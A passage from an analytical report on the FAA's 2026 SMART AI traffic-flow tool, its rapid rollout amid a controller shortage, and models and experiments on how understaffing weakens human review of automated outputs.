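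The committee found that between 2010 and 2024 traffic rose by 4 per cent and the workforce shrank by 13 per cent, yet time on position per controller fell by 4 per cent. Overtime also increased at facilities that were not understaffed. The committee called these trends "perplexing" and suspected inefficient scheduling, so overtime is an unreliable measure of the shortage.

If the committee's figures are comparable, controllers handled about a quarter more traffic per hour on position. This might be because facilities are combining positions or because better equipment is making the work easier. Combining positions would leave controllers less time to check a tool's output, even if they spent no longer on position.

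### What a short-staffed facility can do

In the plan, the FAA lists only two ways to cope when a facility is understaffed: reduce traffic or require overtime. Its other remedies take longer.

| Response | What the FAA says in the plan |
|---|---|
| Reduce traffic | An immediate option; the FAA will also review facilities' opening hours |
| Overtime | Reasonable for illness or bad weather, but chronic use causes fatigue and drives people out |
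| Hiring | 2,200 to 2,400 people a year, limited mainly by training capacity; not enough alone |
| Rescheduling | Could meet the staffing target by raising time on position to five hours |
| Automation | Will reduce workload and errors; no estimate of the hours saved |

The FAA sometimes reduces traffic to protect controllers from overload, although this burdens airlines and passengers. When a government shutdown worsened the shortage in November 2025, the agency ordered cuts of up to 10 per cent in flights at 40 major airports (Fox News, *FAA unveils new air traffic controller hiring plan*).

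The FAA says its new automation capabilities are "designed to improve usability, enhance safety, and reduce controller workload". Its examples are electronic flight strips and text messaging between controllers and pilots, neither of which needs AI. It discusses AI separately, as a way to simulate traffic before the day of departure and balance demand against capacity. SMART supports this kind of planning. The FAA also stresses the need to replace old and unreliable equipment, which would exist even at full staffing. It has kept the hiring goals from its previous plan, so it does not appear to be counting on AI to replace controllers by 2028.

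The FAA's experience with scheduling software does not fit well with the claim that shortages lead to automation. The agency acquired a scheduling package and began testing it with NATCA in fiscal 2012, but never managed to put it into general use. In the 2026 plan, the agency reports that facility managers still draw up schedules by hand and says it is "difficult to understand" why they have no automated tools. The overtime rate more than tripled over the same period.

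## The FAA's SMART tool: from limited trial to national use

The FAA moved much faster with SMART than it had with scheduling software. It began using the tool 91 days after announcing the contract and extended it nationwide 50 days after that. The agency was short of controllers throughout, but the public record gives more support to the claim that it adopted SMART too early than to the claim that the shortage pushed it to do so.

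### How a recommendation reaches a flight

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories. It runs in the cloud alongside the FAA's existing systems and helps people plan traffic, mostly before aircraft take off. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, describes how a recommendation travels:

1. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing.
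2. It predicts where congestion will develop and produces recommendations for avoiding it, such as a different route or departure time.
3. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send recommendations to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages traffic flow nationally.
4. The Command Center passes them to individual control facilities.
5. Managers at each facility accept or refuse them.

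Suppose a control centre expects to be two controllers short on a Friday evening, and so can handle fewer flights than usual. SMART might recommend that some flights leave ten minutes later and that others go around the centre's airspace.

All of this is traffic flow management. SMART does not separate aircraft, which remains the controllers' job. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the company that makes the tool, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that SMART is for traffic managers and "is not about automating air traffic control". Officials have sometimes blurred this distinction. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in the spring that a controller would be able to "deconflict" a flight up to two hours ahead, according to AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*. To a controller, a conflict usually means two aircraft on course to pass too close together, whereas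 the conflicts SMART looks for are mostly cases of too many flights for the available airspace or runways.

### From three vendors to 22 centres

In spring 2026 three companies were competing for the work: Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence. Duffy was asking Congress for $6 billion to $10 billion to bring AI into air traffic control, and Quartz quotes him as saying that it would take time to "develop it, deploy it, debug it, train on it". On 16 June Steve Fulton, an FAA adviser, said that SMART was on track to start in September, with a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. But CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) notes that the agency had not yet announced a vendor and still had to define key functions.

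Six days later, the government announced that Air Space Intelligence had won the contract, which runs for 12 years and is worth $875 million. Alaska Airlines and other carriers already used a similar product from the company, Flyways AI, to plan their flights.

In August, Duffy said the FAA would introduce SMART in stages and finish by spring 2027, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026). Three days before the launch, airlines still could not find out whether they were allowed to opt out, according to a Politico story relayed in Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026).

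Limited use of SMART began on 21 September at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. A collision near Reagan National had killed 67 people in January 2025. The same day that use began, Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend the tool. In Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, he says he had learned that controllers were neither consulted on the tool's design nor trained to use it.

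The controllers' union, NATCA, said it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not assess its effect on the workforce. The union's lack of involvement does not show that the tool went untested, as Nelson notes in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers*. NATCA did not oppose new technology in general. In April its president, Nick Daniels, had said the planned upgrades were "not competition for the controller workforce".

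Talking with FAA administrator Bryan Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries, Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. But on 9 October Beyer and more than two dozen other lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART. They wrote in their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) that they expected a 90-day evaluation before any national deployment. They asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety assessment, whether it had skipped any steps to meet the launch date, how SMART performed in severe weather or with degraded data, and what results would count as success. The following week, most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked Congress's audit office to investigate, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

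On 10 November, day 50 of the 90, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. The FAA did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training in its announcement. On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats, led by Rick Larsen, objected to the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* says they also cited reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

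According to MeriTalk, Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that the FAA had expanded SMART because people in the industry wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region, and that the agency was still validating it with airlines. On this account, the trial continued after 10 November on a larger scale. That is a fair description of a tool that only gives advice, but with the expansion the FAA lost its simplest comparison, between centres that had SMART and centres that did not.

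### Did the shortage drive adoption?

Officials presented SMART as relief for controllers. At the launch, Duffy said it would "reduce stress on air traffic controllers". In June, Bedford listed "easing controller workload" among its benefits in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The FAA had also named modernisation as one of the three pillars of its plan to end the controller shortage, along with hiring and controller efficiency.

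In both quotations, however, relief for controllers is one item in a list that also includes fewer delays. In describing the problem the new software is meant to solve, the June announcement says that the FAA reacts to bottlenecks when it should predict them, leaves available airspace unused, and has staff consult many separate screens and spreadsheets. That description doesn't mention a lack of controllers.

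At the December hearing, Bedford said that SMART grew out of the FAA's project to replace its old traffic flow system with Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS). The FAA chose SMART as a part it could test with airlines while the larger system was still in development. The June announcement had already described SMART as "an enhancement within FMDS" and said that FMDS replaces a decades-old system.

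The FAA would probably have bought something like SMART even with a full roster of controllers, because it had an old flow system to replace and airlines wanted fewer delays. The tool does little to reduce the number of controllers the FAA needs, since it takes over none of the work of separating aircraft. Any relief comes indirectly, from smoother traffic. Dave Riley, the retired controller, called SMART "a step in the right direction" but not a "cure all" for problems such as the staffing shortage.

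The shortage may still have made SMART more attractive. Reducing traffic is one of the FAA's two immediate responses when a facility is short-staffed, and a tool that accounts for where controllers are scarce could help the agency make smaller, better-placed cuts. Neither Duffy nor Bedford gave this reason in these statements.

Politics may explain the hurry better. The transportation department wants to finish its overhaul of air traffic control by the end of 2028, and Duffy has spoken of completing it "before President Trump leaves office". On 17 November, a week after SMART went national, the administration asked Congress for another $50.1 billion. MeriTalk's *Duffy Prioritizes Network, Cloud, and Automation in $50.1B FAA Request* reports that $600 million of this would support strategic traffic flow tools. An agency seeking this money has a reason to want an early success, though there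 is no direct evidence that this affected the dates.

### What 180 rerouted flights can show

When it announced the expansion, the FAA said that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since 21 September, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is an average of 3.6 flights a day and a total of 30 hours saved.

Suppose that none of these 180 reroutes caused a problem, which is more than the FAA claimed. If each reroute has a probability *p* of going wrong, the probability that 180 in a row go right is (1 − *p*)^180. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

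**(1 − *p*)^180 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 180 ≈ 1.7%**

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After *n* cases with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A tool that gave bad advice on one in 60 flights, on average, would have about a 5% chance of completing 180 flights without a mistake.

The true rate may be far lower than 1.7 per cent, and a failure here would normally mean a wasted detour or crowded airspace, not a crash. But the calculation favours SMART by treating the 180 flights as independent. If a faulty weather feed would spoil every reroute on the same day, it makes more sense to count days, and fifty days without a problem leave an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the daily failure rate.

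Finishing the 90 days would have made little difference. At the same pace, SMART would have rerouted 324 flights, and the upper bound would have fallen to about 0.9 per cent. Showing that fewer than one reroute in 10,000 goes wrong takes about 30,000 trouble-free reroutes, or 23 years at 3.6 a day. If each of the 22 centres produced 3.6 a day, it would take just over a year. Rare failures only show up with heavy use, which is an argument for the expansion. But the FAA will learn about them only if it records what happens to each flight, and in the meantime more flights are exposed to whatever faults the tool has. The remaining 40 days would have been more useful for training people and for seeing how SMART performed in different weather.

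The FAA's figures also leave out the advice that managers refused. Infobae cites the magazine *Airways*, which noted that the FAA had not said how often facilities accepted SMART's recommendations. If managers accepted only 180 out of 1,800, the good results may owe more to their judgement than to the tool. A high acceptance rate, though, would not show whether managers were really checking the recommendations. The figures also do not show how often SMART failed to predict congestion.

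Infobae also reports that the FAA did not explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with. To calculate the time saved, the FAA has to estimate how long each flight would have taken on its original route. If that estimate came from SMART's own forecast, any overestimate of a delay would be counted as time saved. A better comparison would use similar flights handled without SMART on the same days. It would also count delays to other aircraft, since a reroute that saves one flight ten minutes but delays two others by six minutes each adds two minutes of delay overall.

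The FAA also has no public benchmark for judging these results. At the hearing, Representative Hank Johnson asked Bedford what benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project and that the software was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no specific benchmark. The FAA may have one internally. If it did not choose one before the trial began, it could easily call almost any result a success.

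The third link in the shortage account, that tools are adopted before anyone has established their reliability, therefore seems fairly well supported here. The FAA may have run tests it hasn't published, but what it has published isn't enough to justify using a tool nationally if the tool's errors matter.

### How much do SMART's errors matter?

The FAA says SMART cannot directly endanger an aircraft. The tool is separate from the software in towers and en route centres, several people review its recommendations, and controllers keep full authority over separation. Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". If SMART sent too many flights towards one centre, controllers there could slow or turn them, and if it stopped working, the FAA could presumably go back to planning traffic as it did in August.

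This is a strong argument, and it is also a reason not to delay, because better planning could prevent some trouble. Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's predictive weather data could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could test this claim by running the tool on the data available before the storm.

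Larsen replied that if SMART left controllers' work unchanged, aviation unions would be saying so too, but "we are hearing the opposite". This argument has some force, but NATCA's public complaint was about being excluded, and the union is not in a position to call SMART dangerous if it cannot assess the tool.

The critics' argument about workload is stronger. Traffic flow management determines how many aircraft reach a controller at once. The October letter includes a question about how SMART's recommendations might affect "already overburdened airspace and air traffic controllers". If a bad recommendation fills a short-staffed sector, the controller has to keep more aircraft apart with less time for each. The FAA's two-page fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, states that controllers remain responsible for separation and that "SMART helps them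 do that." Presumably, then, bad recommendations can make separation harder.

Some of the other objections are hard to judge. House Democrats worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information", a fault associated with language models. News reports describe SMART as predictive analytics, which can also be wrong but usually in different ways. Whether the worry is relevant depends on which AI models the FAA uses, a question put to the agency in the October letter.

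### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, the FAA halted flights across the United States for about four hours. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that airlines had cancelled 5,000 flights and delayed more than 10,000 by 8 p.m. Eastern time. Air Space Intelligence said that neither SMART nor any of its other products had caused the stop, and Duffy also denied any connection. Officials attributed the stop to the telecommunications network.

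In Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), Bedford traces the problem to El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician working for the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a router on 21 October. He returned on 13 November and forced the change through, not knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, and the network shut down. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. Duffy told senators on 2 December that the equipment itself was sound and that the contractor had configured it wrongly. All three explanations place the failure in the network.

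According to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*, Senator Maria Cantwell asked why the installation behind the ground stop had brought down the network when 68 earlier ones had gone without incident. By the rule of three, 68 installations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4.4 per cent, so a failure on the 69th is not especially surprising.

Lawmakers raised the ground stop in the debate about SMART because it had damaged public confidence. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reports that Johnson said at the House hearing that "in the rush to modernize, we are beginning to confuse speed with progress". The letter of 24 November also included a question about what backup would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed. The FAA should have an answer to that question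 regardless of what happened in Arkansas.

### What could each person check?

The FAA relies heavily on human review, so what the reviewers can see matters. Official descriptions list the people in the chain but give little detail about what is on their screens or how much time they have, so the table is partly inferred from their jobs.

| Person | Could probably check | Would find hard to check |
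|---|---|---|
| Specialist in Washington | Whether data is missing, late or inconsistent with its source | Whether a forecast built from 200 data streams is right |
| Command Center manager | Whether a reroute fits the national traffic plan | Conditions at a particular facility |
| Local manager | The facility's own staffing, equipment and workload | Effects on other facilities |
| Airline dispatcher | Fuel, connections and the airline's own flight plan | Other airlines' plans and controllers' workload |
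| Controller | The traffic that arrives | The reasons for a reroute that managers have already accepted |

Several reviewers are much better than one only if they have different information. Suppose three people each catch 80 per cent of bad recommendations. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.8 per cent. If they rely only on the same SMART forecast, they may all miss the same 20 per cent. The local manager is probably the most valuable reviewer, because she knows things about her facility that SMART may have wrong, such as whether a controller has just gone home ill.

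Traffic staff currently have other sources partly because their data is spread across systems. The transportation department complains that weather and airport data are kept separately, and FMDS will put them on one platform. This should save a lot of time, but it may leave managers with no second source to check against.

Bedford's storm shows the same difficulty. If SMART had predicted the storm's movement correctly, a manager looking at the FAA's slower weather picture might have seen no reason for the reroute. She could have refused good advice, or learned to trust SMART over her own display and then had little chance of noticing when its forecast was wrong. Reviewers are least able to check SMART when it has information they lack, which is also when it is most useful.

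Airline dispatchers seem more independent because they work for other organisations and have their own planning tools, but some airlines use Flyways, which is made by the same company as SMART. If the two tools share data or methods, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

Managers seem to have had enough time to review SMART's recommendations so far. They accepted an average of 3.6 reroutes a day, which left plenty of time to examine each one unless they also refused a great many. That could change with national use, depending on how many recommendations SMART makes and how many the reviewers can handle. Lack of preparation is a more immediate concern. The lawmakers had heard from several sources that frontline safety staff received a few days' notice of the launch or none. Someone who has never seen SMART fail will not know which of its recommendations to doubt. The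 October letter also asked whether controllers and traffic specialists could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it, and whether anyone recorded such overrides.

Most of these reviewers are specialists and managers, so the controller shortage is weak evidence that they are overworked. The evidence of thin staffing is stronger among senior officials. According to FedScoop's *Duffy teases changes to tech leadership at Transportation Department*, Sue Lake is the FAA's acting chief AI officer, acting chief information officer and acting assistant administrator for information and technology. Senator Tammy Duckworth told Duffy at the 2 December hearing that "you cannot have one person doing three jobs" during such a complex overhaul.

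## Models of how much a short-staffed team can check

SMART's reviewers have probably had enough time so far, but reviewers of a tool that produces 60 outputs an hour may have much less. Simple models can show when a team runs out of time and how many errors then get through, but their results depend on their inputs, and most of the inputs below are invented.

Suppose a tool produces N outputs an hour, a proper check takes t minutes, and the staff have m minutes an hour for checking. The share of outputs they can check is:

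**c = min(1, m ÷ Nt)**

If a fraction e of the outputs are wrong and a check catches a fraction d of the errors, then:

**Missed errors per hour = N × e × (1 − c × d)**

An AI tool that produces 60 outputs an hour with an error rate of 2 per cent makes 1.2 errors an hour. If each check takes two minutes and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors in the outputs they check, two reviewers can check everything, and 0.12 errors an hour go undetected. One reviewer can check only half the outputs, so 0.66 errors an hour go undetected, 5.5 times as many.

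The increase is this large because the two reviewers were good at checking and had no time to spare. If the team had started with three reviewers, losing one would not have increased missed errors. If reviewers caught only half the errors in the outputs they checked, going from two reviewers to one would multiply missed errors by just 1.5. In this model, a shortage increases missed errors most where reviewers had been catching most of them.

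### Can a better tool make up for missing staff?

| Outputs per hour | Error rate | Missed by two reviewers | Missed by one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| 60 | 1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 0.36% | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 93 | 1% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 120 | 1% | 0.66 | 0.93 |

To make up for the lost reviewer, the tool's error rate has to fall from 2 per cent to 0.36 per cent. Halving the error rate halves the missed errors only if the number of outputs stays the same. One reviewer can check 30 outputs an hour, and the rest go through unchecked. If the number of outputs rises from 60 to 93 an hour, the team misses as many errors as it did before the error rate was halved.

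A team can also become understaffed without losing anyone. If a new tool has half the error rate but produces twice as many outputs, two reviewers miss as many errors as one did with the old tool.

With one reviewer, going from 60 outputs an hour to 120 at half the error rate raises missed errors from 0.66 to 0.93 an hour, but lowers them from 1.1 to 0.8 per hundred outputs. Whether this is worse overall depends on where the extra outputs come from. If they are readings of scans that nobody would otherwise have read, patients are probably better off. If they are low-value reroutes suggested by a planning tool, they bring little benefit to offset the extra errors.

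### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that reviewers choose outputs at random. They will do better if they can tell which outputs are doubtful, and worse if they clear the easy ones first.

It also assumes that a check always takes two minutes. One reviewer could instead spend a minute on each of the 60 outputs. If each minute of a two-minute check catches the same share of the remaining errors, a one-minute check catches 68 per cent, and she misses 0.38 errors an hour instead of 0.66. But if she needs the first minute to open a second source of information, a one-minute check catches nothing.

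Uneven demand increases the number of missed errors. If two reviewers face 40 outputs one hour and 80 the next, and no output can wait, they miss an average of 0.30 errors an hour, although the average workload matches their capacity. A roster that looks adequate over a day may therefore have too few reviewers at the evening peak. The formula also leaves out false alarms, the time needed to correct errors, and any effect of fatigue on detection.

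An institution can count outputs from its logs and estimate staff time from its rosters. It must time some checks to find out how long a proper one takes. The error and detection rates are harder to measure because doing so requires cases whose right answers are known independently. The FAA gave no figures for checking time, error rate or detection rate when it announced SMART's national expansion.

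### When the workload keeps growing

*Flow-by-Flow* starts from the same limit and adds growth. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year while the institution adds a fixed number of reviewers, the workload will eventually exceed their capacity. With no hiring, this takes

**ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g) years**

where s is today's capacity divided by today's workload and g is the workload's annual growth rate. A team that is half occupied and faces 30 per cent growth runs out of capacity in 2.6 years. Adding a tenth of the original staff each year extends this to about 3.9 years. Cutting growth to 15 per cent, with no hiring, extends it to about 5.

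A more accurate AI tool may not reduce the workload much. *Flow-by-Flow* separates judging an output from responding to it, for example by revising a treatment plan. Greater accuracy may make judging quicker, but every accepted output still needs a response.

The growth argument applies mainly to institutions, such as patent offices, that cannot limit how much work outsiders send them. *Flow-by-Flow* explicitly excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the hospital controls its caseload. But the capacity limit still applies there, and a tool can produce more alerts or suggestions per patient even if the number of patients doesn't grow.

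*Flow-by-Flow* describes its capacity limit as an uncalibrated hypothesis, but it cites evidence that time pressure weakens review. When promotions gave them fewer hours per application, patent examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

### Why vigilance costs more as tools improve

Reviewers with enough time may still not bother to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalise this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

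Suppose a proper check takes effort that a reviewer values at $1, and her employer pays her a bonus for every correct output. The AI tool's output is correct 98 per cent of the time if she skips the check and 99.8 per cent if she does it. For those extra 1.8 percentage points to be worth $1 to her, the bonus must be about $56. If the tool's error rate falls to 0.2 per cent and checking still catches nine in ten errors, the bonus must be about $556. The employer pays it on nearly every output, including those she didn't check.

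Yin and colleagues prove that when pay depends linearly on accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the tool's error rate. More complicated payment rules based only on accuracy don't solve the problem. The lower bound they prove on the cost of those rules grows more slowly, but still without limit as p approaches zero.

The proof assumes that pay cannot be negative, but controllers and radiologists may lose their licence or face a lawsuit over a serious error. They are also not usually paid per correct output. A severe penalty can motivate them without costing the employer much, because it is rarely imposed. But it has to become more severe as the tool improves, because skipping a check is then less likely to lead to trouble. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary written with the help of generative AI,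 warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. It suggests that some organisations may rationally choose a less reliable tool because it keeps people engaged.

Understaffing probably makes this problem worse, though it is not part of the argument. If an exhausted reviewer values the same effort at $2, the bonus has to double.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for catching them. If one output in 20 contains a planted error and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of these, a bonus of about $22 is enough. The employer pays it on fewer than one output in 20, so the average cost is about $1 per output, however accurate the tool is. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted cases, and the employer has to withdraw any that reviewers miss before someone acts on them. Planted cases also take time to check, so adding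 three an hour to the workload of the two fully occupied reviewers in the earlier example would raise the real errors they miss from 0.12 to 0.17 an hour.

### When the automated checker stops working

In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation kept less human skill when it had a better automated checker, even though it counted all the harm from missed errors as its own cost. When the checker already finds most errors, extra human skill adds less, so the organisation pays for less practice. The best checker still gave the best results overall, with 8.8 per cent of errors missed over the long run compared with 15.0 per cent for the weakest. During outages, however, the organisation missed 41.3 per cent of errors if it had the best checker and 23.0 per cent if it had the weakest. The reduction in skill depends on skill and software substituting for each other. If a tool makes expertise more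 valuable, improving the tool may not reduce the incentive to maintain that expertise.

An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill in reserve. In simulations using the middle of the three checkers, an organisation that bore all the harm detected 50 per cent of errors at the start of an outage, while one that bore 30 per cent detected 23 per cent. This result strengthens the earlier concern about a hospital that pays for only a tenth of the harm its tool causes.

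Retraining after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose a team loses a tenth of its checking ability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To meet its minimum standard throughout, the team must start with

**1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37**

times the ability it needs. Gan and Gan chose these numbers for illustration, but the calculation matters for air traffic control, where new controllers take years to qualify. Trainees who are already close to qualifying reduce the reserve a service needs.

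Gan and Gan also propose a protocol for measuring this reserve:

1. Define the errors people must catch and the information they would still have without the checker.
2. Test them on new cases with known answers, both with and without the checker, and count false alarms as well as misses.
3. Test the checker alone on the same cases.
4. Repeat the tests over time, and record how much practice and training people actually had.
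5. Find out how long it takes to train someone or bring in help.

The tests use a standard measure of detection called d′, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate after both are converted to z-scores. People who catch 50 per cent of errors with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate have a d′ of 1.645, or 2.7 when squared. The model adds the squared values for independent sources of evidence. If the squared d′ of people using the checker is lower than their unaided value plus the checker's, they may be deferring to it too much, or the two may be relying on overlapping evidence.

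People working unaided would need a squared score of 8.6 to catch 90 per cent of errors with the same rate of false alarms. A test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases is precise enough to distinguish 2.7 from 8.6, but not to detect one period's loss of skill. At two minutes a case, even this test would take each reviewer nearly seven hours without the checker and nearly seven more with it, which a short-staffed service may find hard to spare.

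### Starting from an AI draft

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models safety engineers, who try to list every way a machine could hurt someone. In his example, an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and an AI finds 65 per cent. If the engineer starts from the AI's list, she spends most of her time verifying it, looks less widely for other hazards, and doubts the ones the AI left out. She also has 40 per cent less time because management expects the AI to speed up the work. Together they find only 68 per cent:

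**0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68**

Here 0.168 is the share of the engineer's ability to find new hazards that she keeps after seeing the AI's list, and 0.6 is the share of her time that remains. These values are illustrative guesses. Siddique says the AI would need to find 74 per cent of hazards for the pair to match the engineer alone, but his formula gives about 84 per cent.

He compares a rushed engineer who has AI with an unrushed engineer who doesn't. If a shortage would rush her anyway, by his assumptions she would find only 51 per cent alone, and the AI draft improves the result. The draft makes the result worse only if it causes management to cut her time, or if she would otherwise have had enough time.

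Restoring the engineer's time while she still starts from the AI's draft raises the result only from 68 to 70 per cent. If she has all her time and writes her own list before seeing the AI's, the result rises to 90 per cent. With the same 40 per cent cut in her time, it falls to about 67 per cent. In this model, working independently protects against the AI's influence only if she has enough time to do it.

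### The feedback loop

These models suggest how a shortage could become permanent. A tool relieves an understaffed team, and managers conclude that they need fewer people. The remaining staff do less of the work themselves and lose some of their skill. They then check fewer outputs, check them less well, and depend more on the tool. Siddique describes part of this process as a "time compression ratchet", in which managers shorten schedules, see no harm, and shorten them again.

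The harm can go unnoticed because an institution mostly sees the errors its reviewers catch. The table continues the original example, with 1.2 tool errors an hour and an assumed fall in detection to 70 per cent when reviewers lose practice.

| Stage | Errors caught per hour | Errors missed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two practised reviewers | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| One practised reviewer | 0.54 | 0.66 |
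| One reviewer out of practice | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Half of that reviewer's time | 0.21 | 0.99 |

Recorded errors fall by four-fifths, but the tool is as unreliable as before. A manager who looked only at the log could conclude that the tool had improved and that another cut was safe.

Practice may also be harder to preserve when the tool is good. *The Institutional Window* (2026) discusses a result by Singh and colleagues in which people learn from cases where the AI fails and lose skill when they are not engaged. To keep their skill constant, they must work a share of cases equal to

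**γ ÷ (φπ + γ)**

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how quickly people learn from failures, and γ is how quickly their skill fades. If φ is five times γ, they need to work 67 per cent of cases when the AI fails a tenth of the time, and 91 per cent when it fails 2 per cent of the time. The effect weakens if people also learn by checking correct outputs. It disappears if those teach them as much as failures do.

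Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, likewise model the effect of AI assistance on skill and find that more assistance can reduce productivity. None of these papers measures the whole loop in a real institution. Clinical studies have measured some loss of unaided performance, which is only one part of the loop. Gan and Gan suggest introducing a checker to different teams in random order and regularly testing their unaided performance, which could show whether the checker causes the decline.

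### When the loop would not arise

The loop depends on managers using the time a tool saves to cut staff or checking. Suppose a service handles 60 cases an hour, and each takes six minutes by hand. It needs six people but has four. If checking a tool's output takes two minutes per case, two people can check everything. If the service keeps all four, they can check the tool's output on half the cases and do the other half by hand to stay in practice. This relieves the shortage without reducing checking or skill. The FAA has kept its controller hiring goals, so its published plans don't show the cuts that would start the loop.

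A tool can also reduce the work of checking if it reliably marks its doubtful outputs. If it marks half of its outputs as doubtful and that half contains 90 per cent of the errors, a single reviewer who checks only that half will miss 0.23 errors an hour instead of 0.66. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best arrangement was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the rest. People in their experiment made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, so asking them to review those cases too may add little. But the method fails if the tool gives wrong outputs with high confidence, as it might if its weather data were out of date. Doubtful cases may also take longer than two minutes to check.

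The institution could also use only outputs that someone has checked. A shortage of reviewers would then produce a visible queue instead of hidden errors, and managers would have a reason to hire more reviewers or reduce the number of outputs. This is practical for a routine scan or a proposed reroute, but much less practical for an emergency call.

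## Experiments on reliance under workload and time pressure

In the capacity models, a reviewer with time for a proper check catches the same share of errors however busy she is. Psychologists can test this assumption by giving people an imperfect automated aid, making them busier, and counting how many of the aid's errors they catch. Extra work might let more errors through, either by making people worse at inspecting the evidence or by making them more willing to accept the aid's answer. The experiments show fairly consistently that hurried people inspect the evidence badly, but the results are mixed on whether they also defer more to the aid.

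### Monitoring alone and monitoring with other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the most useful comparison for the shortage account. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. In the full version, they kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. The automation reset most of the gauges that drifted out of range. If it missed one, the participant had to notice and press a key.

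*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the three-task version in detail. Twenty-four adults faced 16 gauge faults every ten minutes and had ten seconds to catch each one that the automation missed. For some, the automation caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute period, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one period to the next.

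After the first 40 minutes, participants with alternating automation were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. Those with steady automation caught far fewer, and whether their automation caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference. Participants in the steady group seem to have relaxed because their automation was predictable, even when it missed almost half the faults. Both groups did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the alternating group had not neglected its other work. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but did not catch up.

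People who had only the gauges to watch detected the automation's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. People who also had two other tasks monitored the same kind of aid poorly. This difference is the best evidence that workload itself causes poor monitoring.

This evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers told participants in the three-task version to concentrate on tracking and fuel, so the effect of the workload can't be separated from the effect of that instruction. In an understaffed control room, heavier workloads and instructions about priorities would probably occur together. The monitoring-only result also comes from a separate experiment, which seems to have had just 16 participants.

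Another experiment in the 1992 report supports the case for automation. Participants again had three tasks, and the computer took over one of them for ten minutes at a time. They tracked the target better when the computer handled the gauges or the fuel, and they watched the gauges better when it handled one of the other tasks. But the benefit for monitoring the gauges shrank with practice. Afterwards, participants reported noticing only 25 to 50 per cent of the small faults researchers planted in the automated task. They were relying on memory, so they may have noticed more at the time.

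### Controllers with a conflict detector

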